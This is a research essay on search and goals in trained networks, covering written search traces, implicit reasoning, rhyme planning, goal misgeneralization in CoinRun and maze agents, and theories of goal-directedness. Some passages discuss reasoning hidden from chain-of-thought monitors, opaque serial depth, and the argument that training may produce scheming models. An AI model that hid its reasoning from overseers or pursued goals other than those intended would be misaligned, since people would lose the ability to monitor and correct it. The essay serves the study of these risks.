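In one version of the experiment, A\* always broke ties in the same way, so each maze had only one correct text. On more than 90% of new mazes, the models wrote thousands of tokens (the words and numbers that make up the text) without an error. Models trained only on mazes and their shortest paths needed far more training examples to match even the weakest model that wrote out a search, and their success rate fell quickly as the mazes grew.

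Lehnert and colleagues repeated the comparison on Sokoban, using 7-by-7 boards with two boxes. These boards are smaller than the ones the DRC learned on. They sampled 64 answers to each of 200 new puzzles and counted a puzzle as a success if any of the 64 was a shortest solution.

| What the model learned to write | Parameters | Puzzles with a shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 45 million | 86.8% |
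| Solution only | about 750 million | 92.2% |
| Full A\* search, then solution | 45 million | 90.8% |
| Shortened search, then solution | 45 million | 93.7% |

The difference between 93.7% and 92.2% is within the margin of error, so written search did not clearly beat the largest network without it. But written search let a network with about a seventeenth of the parameters do as well, though it used much more computation on each puzzle. A\* takes so many steps to solve Sokoban puzzles that some of the written searches were almost 100,000 tokens long, and the researchers trained only on those of up to 10,000 tokens.

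Searchformer, the model in the last row, learned from its own best searches. The researchers first trained a model on a version of A\* that broke ties at random, so that it could write different searches for the same puzzle. The model wrote 32 answers to each training puzzle. From the answers that ended in a shortest solution, the researchers picked the one with the shortest text, and if it was shorter than the text in the training set, they replaced that text with it. After training on the new texts and repeating the procedure twice more, they had a model whose searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A\*. However, when a model found a correct solution that was not the shortest, its text was usually longer than that of A\*.

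### Learning from searches that fail

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model on searches that often reached no solution at all. Their task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a small example in the same format, with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10:

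1. The search tries 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. It still has to use the 3, but 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7 both miss the target.
2. It goes back to the start and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6. These give 11 and 1, so this branch fails too.
3. It goes back again and tries 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5. Adding them gives 10.

A text that contains only the solution starts with 2 + 3 = 5. A model trained on such texts has to pick the right first operation without trying others. If it picks 2 × 5, it has had no training examples of how to recover.

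Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 searches for problems with four starting numbers and a target between 10 and 100. They used 12 search strategies, which explored either one branch at a time or several side by side. Only 57% of the searches reached the target. A 250-million-parameter model trained from scratch on all 500,000 searches solved 51.27% of problems with new sets of starting numbers. An identical model trained on 500,000 correct solutions solved 25.73%. The gap was similar for targets that neither model had seen in training.

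The model that searched did slightly worse than the average strategy it had learned from. But those strategies had a program to carry out each operation, while the model had to predict the results using a learned world model. It made about two arithmetic errors per search, and an error could lead it to reject a good branch or accept a bad one.

A written search can also be too long for the model, which could handle at most 4,096 tokens, while a search with five starting numbers can take 60,000. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compares search strategies for Countdown and finds none that gives both the shortest texts and the most correct solutions. Keeping fewer branches at each level shortens the text but misses more solutions.

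### Dropping steps from the text

Another way to shorten the text is to leave out steps that the network can learn to do internally. Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, built on Searchformer and randomly removed parts of the A\* text during training. The text has two kinds of entry, one for finding a square and one for continuing the search from it, and each lists the square's two cost numbers. Su and colleagues used four levels of removal:

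1. remove the entries for continuing from a square
2. also remove the cost numbers
3. also remove 30% of the entries for finding a square, chosen at random
4. remove the whole search and keep only the path

In the maze experiments, each training example had a 45% chance of keeping its full text and a one-in-six chance of being assigned to each of levels 1, 2 and 3. It had only a 5% chance of showing the maze followed directly by its path.

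At the second level, the text omits the costs but still lists squares in the order in which A\* found them, which depends on those costs. To predict the next square well, the network has to compute a substitute for the missing numbers in its layers. At the third level, an entry may be missing between two others, so one pass through the network has to cover more than one step of the search. Training adjusts the weights until the network can do this. For every new maze, the network then does within the remaining passes the work it would otherwise have done in text.

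Once Dualformer is trained, the user can set it to write only the path (fast mode), write a search first (slow mode), or choose between the two (auto mode). The table gives results for 1,000 new mazes of 30 by 30 squares. As before, a maze counts as a success if any of 64 answers was a shortest path.

| Model | Mazes with a shortest path | Length of written search |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on solutions only | 30% | None |
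| Dualformer, fast mode | 80% | None |
| Trained on full A\* text | 93.3% | More than 1,500 tokens on average |
| Dualformer, auto mode | 96.6% | 59.9% shorter |
| Dualformer, slow mode | 97.6% | 45.5% shorter |

The first two rows are the best evidence that work moved from the written search into the weights. Both networks have 15 million parameters, learned from 100,000 mazes, and write only the path, so they do about the same amount of computing on a new maze. The 50-point difference must come from what Dualformer learned from the searches in its training data. Success rates can't show whether fast mode runs a compressed search in its layers or recognizes good routes in some other way.

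Taking the best of 64 answers is generous, since someone has to check them all. But Su and colleagues also scored each answer separately. A path that failed got 0, and a path that succeeded got the shortest possible length divided by its own length. Fast mode averaged above 0.9, so more than 90% of its answers must have reached the goal. Its main weakness was in finding the shortest path, which it missed in all 64 attempts for a fifth of the largest mazes.

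### Removing the written reasoning altogether

Language models also write out reasoning that is not a search, such as the intermediate results of a calculation. This text is called a chain of thought. Several groups have tried to train models to stop writing it but still benefit from having learned it.

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) uses a teacher model that writes out its steps. For 12 × 3, the teacher writes 6 + 30 before it gives 36. A second network, the emulator, learns to predict the teacher's internal activations from the question alone. A model can then use the predicted activations to answer without writing the steps.

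*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) describes a simpler method called stepwise internalization. A model first learns to work out 12 × 34 in writing, as 48 + 360 = 408. The researchers then delete the written steps a little at a time and continue training after each deletion. The steps here take six tokens, and by stage 6 the model goes directly from the question to 408. At each stage the model has to compute only a little more internally, and it can still use the steps that remain.

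A third approach, which Su and colleagues attribute to Yu and colleagues, trains a model on the answers it reached through long reasoning, but leaves out the reasoning. It is called distilling System 2 into System 1, after psychology's terms for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, intuitive thinking. This is distillation in the sense used earlier, except that the same model carries out both the slow process and the fast one.

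Some models reason in latent steps, passing internal activations from one step to the next without turning them into words. Training these models can be unstable if the only signal is whether the final answer is right, so *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a training signal for each latent step. The models still do extra computation on each problem, so an absence of written reasoning doesn't mean that the answer came from stored skill alone.

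### How many steps fit in one pass

A long calculation may not fit into a single pass through a transformer, because the number of layers is fixed and information within a pass moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A step that needs another step's result has to take place in a later layer, so the number of steps that must happen in sequence matters more than the total. In 12 × 34, for example, the products 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 don't depend on each other, so a network can compute them in parallel and then add them.

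Writing a token lifts the limit, because the token becomes part of the input to the next pass and starts again at the lowest layer. A network with L layers that writes n tokens before it answers can pass information through up to

$$L(n+1)$$

layers in sequence. With 50 layers and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, that is about 50,000 layers, compared with 50 for an immediate answer. A later pass can also read the activations of earlier ones directly, but only from lower layers. Any route that avoids the written tokens is therefore still at most L layers long. A longer question doesn't help either, because the network processes all its tokens in parallel.

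A network can search more than one step per layer by joining short stretches of path into longer ones, as the transformers that learned to search graphs did. Such shortcuts exist only for some problems. Nobody knows one for repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a large number whose factors are unknown, so a model would have to do those squarings one after another.

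Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this limit into a measure for comparing network designs, building on a definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2026. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation that never passes through something a person can read, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, that chain runs through the layers of a single pass. In a model that feeds its activations back without writing them out, the chain grows with every latent step. The measure gives an upper limit on unwritten reasoning, and a network may do much less than the limit allows.

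Recent models have solved hard problems without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also help. However, the time a student needs doesn't show how many dependent steps a model performs, because the network may recognize the type of problem at once or do in parallel what the student does in sequence.

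### A rhyme chosen in advance

A pass can also prepare for words that the model will write later. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that ends with it.

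In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of the second method in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model began writing the second line, its activations already represented two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Such a word counts as a represented end if replacing it makes the line lead somewhere else. Representing two candidates counts as a search only if the model also compares how a line toward each would turn out.

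*What's the plan?* (2026) divides this kind of planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents the coming rhyme early, for instance at the end of the first line. In backward planning, that representation influences the words in between so that they lead up to the rhyme. For example, if a model is going to answer "elephant", backward planning could make it write "an" rather than "a" before that word. The study reports evidence of planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

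Other studies find less evidence of planning, especially in small models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Qwen-3 models by steering the activations that represent the rhyme. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed the rhyme at the end of the line, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the steering and gave each model the words it had written before the new rhyme. If those words had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have continued to it, but it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the test used only couplets that the models had rhymed successfully at first, but it suggests that the words before the rhyme did little to prepare for a particular ending.

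Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a network where a probe can detect the coming rhyme from places where replacing the activations changes it. The chess studies needed the same distinction.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applied the stricter test to models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The researchers changed the activations at the line break in every way their tools suggested and had the models compose 8,640 lines, but the rhyme stayed the same. The same changes did redirect the rhyme when the researchers made them just before the model wrote the rhyming word, and their effect disappeared within six words. These models seem to choose the rhyme only as they write it. Claude 3.5 Haiku may plan because it is much larger, or the small models may plan in a form that the tools didn't detect. Either way, the report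 of planning in models with only 1 billion parameters is hard to reconcile with this result, though the two studies used different methods.

Planning a rhyme means looking only one line ahead, but a chain of thought can run to thousands of words. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied this longer range by training small add-on networks to predict later words, the final answer and the length of the reasoning from the model's activations at each step. Across 12 datasets from different fields, it found no plan for the whole chain. This fits the view that long reasoning depends on the written text, with the model planning only a little way ahead on each pass.

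### Choosing what to write

A written search is online search, but every token in it comes from a policy that training has fixed. If x is the question, z the written reasoning and y the answer, the model's probability of producing both is

$$P_\theta(y,z\mid x)=P_\theta(z\mid x)\;P_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor is a policy for what text to write, and the second is a policy for answering given that text. Both use the same trained weights θ.

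In Countdown, the first policy matters a great deal. With four numbers there are 24 possible first moves (6 pairs times 4 operations), then 12 second moves and 4 third moves, for a total of 1,152 sequences. A limit of 4,096 tokens leaves fewer than four tokens per sequence, too few to write them all out, so the model has to choose which to try. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left the reasons for these choices out of the training text. The text shows which branch the search explores next but not how promising each branch is, so the network has to estimate that internally.

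Further training improved the stored skill behind these judgements without changing the format of the search. Gandhi and colleagues used two methods that favoured searches ending in a correct solution, one of which also rewarded short searches. The methods raised the success rate by about 5 and 6 percentage points. The improved models also solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the original strategies had failed on when the researchers generated the data, and about 4% of problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve. Both models spent more of their search on numbers close to a factor of the target and made fewer arithmetic errors. The model rewarded for short searches also came to search less like each of the 12 strategies.

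More text therefore helps only if the policy is reasonably likely to write the right branch. If the model almost never writes the operation that a solution needs, it may write thousands of tokens on other branches, much as KataGo made millions of visits without finding the danger to its ring of stones. In auto mode, Dualformer's policy also determines whether it writes out a search. If a hard maze resembles easy ones from training, the network may output a path directly and skip the search that would have found a better one.

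## Agents that get past every obstacle and head for the wrong end

In Countdown, the question includes the target number, but an agent that learns from reward alone has to work out its target from the outcomes that earned reward, and several targets may fit those outcomes. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) showed that such an agent can keep its skill in new levels but use it to reach something other than what the reward was for. The paper's 2022 revision calls this goal misgeneralization.

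### The coin at the far wall

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and other hazards to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it on levels with the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the far wall.

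The agent's success rate is a misleading measure of whether it sought coins, because it picked up coins that happened to be in its way. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that just moved right, with random jumps, got the coin in 55.50%, and skill at avoiding hazards could explain the gap. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the far wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

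Even "reach the far wall" was the wrong description of what the agent had learned to do. Along with its policy, the agent had learned a critic, which estimates the value of each situation during training. The critic gave its highest values next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Koch and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. A policy directed at the situations the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

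In the training levels, an agent has to jump over the same pit whether it is trying to get the coin, reach the wall or move right, so a successful jump does not show which of the three it is pursuing. To find out, Koch and colleagues had to separate the coin from the wall, and then the wall from the rightward direction.

The researchers say that an agent has an objective if describing it that way helps predict what it does, without assuming that it stores a target. To distinguish misdirected skill from lack of skill, they compared two explanations of a path through a grid: the agent was heading for some square, or it was reacting by fixed rules to whatever was in front of it. The measure gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former square was goal-directed, the same as for a path to the real goal. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route scored 0.067.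 The researchers scripted these paths themselves, so the result supports the measure but adds no evidence about the trained agents.

### Corners, colours and keys

In a second experiment, the agent had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When Koch and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They suspected that both agents had learned a direction because it was simpler to act on than an object, so they designed another maze where the reward, a yellow gem, was in a random place and position didn't help. Given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, the agent almost always went to the star. In the revised paper, an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 tests. It is debatable whether these agents made a mistake, since nothing in training determined whether colour or shape mattered.

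In the last experiment, the agent kept pursuing a means to its reward after it was no longer useful. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

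### How often training has to separate the ends

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Doing so in even 2% of levels cut the rate at which the agent ran past the coin to about a third. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

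Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that an agent may not learn the intended goal even if a small share of training levels require different behaviour for that goal than for a substitute. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and this share is α. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses nothing in the other levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If α is 1%, the gap is at most 0.01, and training may never close it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for training environments that are ambiguous between two goals. Both proofs show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not how likely that is.

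Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three small grid worlds, which the table compares with CoinRun.

| Environment | What earned reward | Substitute | Share of separating levels that largely prevented the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin | Moving right | 2%, the smallest share tested |
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese | Top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese | Dish | About 1% |
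| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

These figures are for ordinary training, which draws levels at fixed rates. The alternative is to search for levels in which the agent has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best possible score. For a policy π in level θ, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where V is the expected score. An agent that ignores the cheese has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner, but a lot when it is somewhere else. A training program that favours high regret will therefore keep returning to the levels that expose the mistake.

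In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels separated the ends. The strongest method worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 did. But it used exact best scores, which the researchers obtained by solving each maze. With estimated best scores, the same method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Regret-based methods also can't help if the designer doesn't know what the reward should be in the unusual levels.

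### Redirecting a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a network that Langosco's group had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 squares. The network sees the whole maze, has no memory and computes each move in a single pass through 15 convolutional layers. Nobody gave it a search procedure, and Mini and colleagues did not test whether it had learned one.

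This network reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,200 mazes where the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner, so it was not simply heading for one wrong end. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, and it was more likely to do so when the cheese was near the corner. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese also seemed to matter, though only the walking distance should. That evidence is weaker, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%.

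About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 that had high values where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with activations from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move at the fork changed. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same position. The channels therefore carry the position of the cheese, along with some other information.

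The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to 5.5. Cheese normally produces a value of about 0.6 there. The agent often went to the part of the maze that matched the changed activation and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the direct path to a target square and averaged the probabilities of its t moves:

$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

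With the cheese removed, this measure averaged 0.647 over all the squares of 13-by-13 mazes when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either, so the network must also track cheese in other ways.

These numbers are not success rates. If the agent had a 0.647 probability of choosing the right move at each of ten steps, it would follow the whole path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, although it could still arrive after some detours.

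The redirection also worked less well for squares farther from the route to the top right corner. With seven of the channels changed, the measure fell from about 0.9 for squares on that route to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it, though the agent was still more likely to go to distant squares than before the change. So a network without any known search can have an adjustable target, but this network's target was easiest to move to places near the route that training had already favoured. The edits to the Sokoban agent's plan changed parts of a route, whereas this edit supplied only a destination and the network found the moves.

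### A new end or a false location

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. They calculated it at the starting square and subtracted it from the activations wherever the agent went. In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the agent mostly headed for the top right instead.

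Subtracting the vector probably removes the information that there is cheese at a particular place. It often produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the maze, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. If the vector measured how strongly the network seeks cheese, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more, but this had almost no effect.

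The redirected network may likewise still be heading for cheese, with false information about where the cheese is. That would be like moving a rat's food rather than spoiling it. The changed activation still counts as a represented end, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone can make the network seek something other than cheese.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an experiment that comes closer. An agent learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. In a test maze without locks, it could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Like the agent in the keys-and-chests experiment, it kept pursuing a means it no longer needed.

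Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. The agent still found its way competently, so the change affected its choice of target more than its navigation. But activations in this layer normally rise as the agent collects keys, so the addition may only have made the network act as if the agent already had the blue key. The results also come from one small network trained on one game, and mostly from a single point in training.

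### Robot arms and language models

More recent studies have found a similar problem in vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model told to pick up salad dressing reached to where the bottle usually stood, even after the researchers had removed it. The model made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, and the models still tended to pick up the original one.

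*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested six models by swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Five almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

The arm could have returned there because the scene looked familiar or because the instruction named a familiar object. To find out, the researchers asked for a different object. For some models, this barely changed where the arm went. But π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 moved to where the newly requested object had been in training, rather than to the object in front of the camera. So the instruction did determine the destination for these three.

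A robot arm that reaches for an empty spot is weaker evidence than CoinRun that an agent's skills can transfer to new situations without the intended goal. The arm may only be repeating a memorized movement, while the CoinRun agent had to get past hazards in levels it had never seen.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a way to deliberately produce such failures in language models. The starting model is a mixture of policies whose behaviour depends on the type of task. Reinforcement learning gives more weight to the policies that earn high rewards on the training tasks. Suppose two policies answer coding questions equally well, but only one follows the user's instructions on other tasks. Training on coding questions would not favour the policy that follows instructions, and would favour the other if its code were slightly better.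 Because the researchers choose the policies in the mixture, the method can show how a failure arises but not how often ordinary training would cause it.

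## Whether flexible behaviour without search shows a real goal

Koch and colleagues could say the CoinRun agent had an objective because this helped predict its behaviour, although nobody had found a search inside it or a state that represented its target. Some researchers think a goal requires a search, and others think it requires at least a state that represents the target. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a reliable pattern of behaviour is enough. Goal reductionists hold that the word "goal" only summarizes the pattern.

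A maze makes these positions easier to compare. Suppose it is flat, with its entrance and exit on the outer edge and 40 inner passages that can each be open or shut. Four robots get out whenever there is a way out:

- The planner reads the layout, compares routes and takes the shortest.
- The network robot takes the layout and the exit's position as input and uses stored skill to output each turn in a single pass.
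- The table robot looks up each turn in a list that covers every layout.
- The wall-follower keeps its right hand on the wall, which always works in a maze of this kind.

### Search scored by a represented objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) takes the strictest position. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running such a search, because its designer did the optimizing. In the paper's terms, the cap has a purpose, since someone optimized it to hold water in, but it has no goal, since it doesn't optimize for anything itself.

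Behaviour can't settle whether a system has a real goal, because everything maximizes some objective. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly maximizes an objective that gives 1 for whatever bottle caps do and 0 for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimizer's behaviour to fit a more interesting objective, because an optimizer computes every action by the same standard, even in situations training never covered. But they describe this as an assumption, and say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

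Of the four robots, only the planner has a goal in this sense. Trained networks are harder to classify. The chess program that Ruoss and colleagues built scores every legal move by its estimated chance of winning and plays the best, so it arguably meets the definition with a search one move deep. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained on the same dataset outputs a move directly, without scoring the alternatives. It would be odd if looping over 30 moves gave the first program a goal that the second lacks. The Sokoban agent builds competing routes and selects one, but researchers have found no function inside it that scores a whole plan.

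Hubinger and colleagues also predicted that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Networks now play at master level in a single pass. The studies of their internals found look-ahead along one line of moves and some signs of a second, which is much less than a tree search, so either the prediction was wrong or the networks contain a search that nobody has found.

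### A state that stands for the end

On a less demanding view, a system has a real goal if it represents an end and that representation guides its action. This fits a philosophical tradition that explains actions by beliefs, desires and intentions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe that tradition as treating an agent's reason for acting as an internal state that causes the action. By this standard, the network robot has a goal as well as the planner. So does the network that Mini and colleagues redirected by changing one activation, and perhaps the taxi network with its compass.

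Even a thermostat meets this standard, because its setting stands for a temperature and turning the dial changes where its behaviour leads. Under the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's stricter criterion for animals, an action is goal-directed if it depends both on knowledge that the action produces an outcome and on the outcome's current value. The devaluation experiments with rats test the second condition. A thermostat fails the first, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room.

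Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, says that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, but that those that use a model of their environment to search forward are capable of something more, which we may reasonably call action for reasons. A learner with a successor map can pass Dickinson's devaluation test and still fall short of this higher form of agency, because it adjusts at once when a reward loses its value but does no forward search.

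A Q-learner fails the devaluation test until it has new experience of the outcome. But *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that agents without planning have a kind of intentionality, comparable to fast, intuitive human thought. The disagreement is over how much a system must be able to do with an outcome before it counts as the system's goal.

We can also misread what an edit inside a network has changed. The redirected maze network may still have been heading for cheese, with the edit changing only where it represented the cheese to be. A proper devaluation test would leave that represented position alone and change only the cheese's value to the network.

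Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which mice learned the general structure of a task, and cells in their brains tracked progress through it. They conclude that the mice did not need to represent a particular goal explicitly to reach it. I find this evidence less decisive than they do, because progress has to be towards something, and the brain may represent that goal indirectly.

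### Reliable patterns of behaviour

For Dennett, a system can have a goal without search or a state of this kind. We take the "intentional stance" towards a system when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Dennett treats this as one level of explanation, which we use when a system is too complex to predict from its physics or its design. Several descriptions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. On this view, all four robots count as trying to get out of the maze.

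Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, traces an older theory of goals to work on self-regulating machines in the 1940s. On this theory, a system is directed at an outcome if its behaviour is plastic and persistent. Plastic behaviour reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different paths. Persistent behaviour compensates for disturbances, as a falcon does when its prey changes course. A heat-seeking missile counts as goal-directed for the same reasons. If this theory is right, getting past obstacles is most of what having a goal consists of, not just evidence of one.

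The theory has difficulty with systems that fail to reach their goals. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching fits a cat that is waiting for a mouse, but also one that is waiting for a bird. Tugby argues that we can't easily fix this by asking what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared, because the obvious ways of spelling that out either have counterexamples or become empty. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that we can't reduce to statements about what a system would do.

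The CoinRun experiments put the repair into practice, but each test ruled out only the alternatives that the researchers had thought to separate.

The wall-follower has the same ambiguity. In every layout of the original maze, "it is trying to get out" correctly predicts where it ends up. But if we ask it to reach a lamp beside a free-standing wall in the middle, it may follow the outer wall forever without coming near the lamp. Dennett could easily accept this, since "it follows the wall" predicts more of its behaviour than "it is trying to get out". However, anyone who inferred a goal from a trillion successful escapes, and expected the robot to use the same skill to reach a new destination, would have been wrong.

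### A list of every right answer

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that behaviour cannot settle whether a system thinks, even if we know how it would respond to everything. Suppose a team lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible, and stores the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and it repeats this process for each later reply.

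This machine would reply sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list. The machine searches that list, but it doesn't predict and compare the results of different replies, so it isn't doing online search. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. His argument only rules out certain kinds of processing, so Martians with a psychology very different from ours could still be intelligent.

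One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block assumes roughly 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible strings for an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the argument concerns what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

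For real systems, the size of the table does matter. The 40 passages give 2^40 layouts, or about 1.1 trillion. If the robot only has to choose left or right at the entrance, a full table takes one bit per layout, or about 137 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary disk, so the table robot is much easier to build than Block's machine. With 100 passages, the table would need about 10^30 bits, and nobody could store it.

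Now suppose the network robot has a million weights of 32 bits each. It can store at most 32 million bits, about 34,000 times too few for the 40-passage table. It doesn't have to be right every time, but this helps less than one might expect. If left and right were equally common and the correct turns in different layouts had nothing to do with each other, getting 90% of them right would still take about

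$$\big(1-H(0.1)\big)\times 2^{40}\approx 0.53\times 1.1\times 10^{12}\approx 5.8\times 10^{11}\ \text{bits}$$

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. That is still 18,000 times what the network can hold. So a small network that handles most of the layouts must exploit something that they have in common.

What they have in common need not involve search or a goal. The wall-follower relies on a fact about flat mazes and needs almost no memory. Block considers a similar point about intelligence. We could require a system to respond sensibly without needing exponentially growing amounts of computation, which would exclude the huge list. Block answers that this requirement already makes intelligence depend on internal processing. He adds that it might still count other unintelligent machines as intelligent, such as one that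 imitates a philosopher by calculating the movements of every particle in the philosopher's body.

Hubinger and colleagues have an argument that leads from large numbers of situations to search. Suppose training has P bits of "optimization power" to spend, and that producing a network that can do x bits of optimizing when it acts costs f(x) of them. Training divides what remains among N situations that each need a completely different policy. The best choice of x is then

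$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

If each bit of search takes 1,000 bits of training, adding one removes 1,000/N bits of tuning from each of N situations and gives each one bit of search. This is a net gain whenever N is more than 1,000. If N were 1.1 trillion, search would be far better than tuning for each situation. But N counts only situations that need different policies, and the wall-follower uses the same policy in all of them. The argument therefore applies to varied environments only to the extent that no rule requiring less training than search covers them.

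### Goals as summaries of behaviour

One argument for expecting AI systems to scheme is that many more goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave well for its own sake, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that this argument relies on what they call goal realism, the picture of a system that stores a goal in one part and has a separate part that pursues whatever goal is stored. On their own view, goal reductionism, a trained system has a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate. These heuristics produce behaviour that people may then find convenient to describe as the pursuit of a goal.

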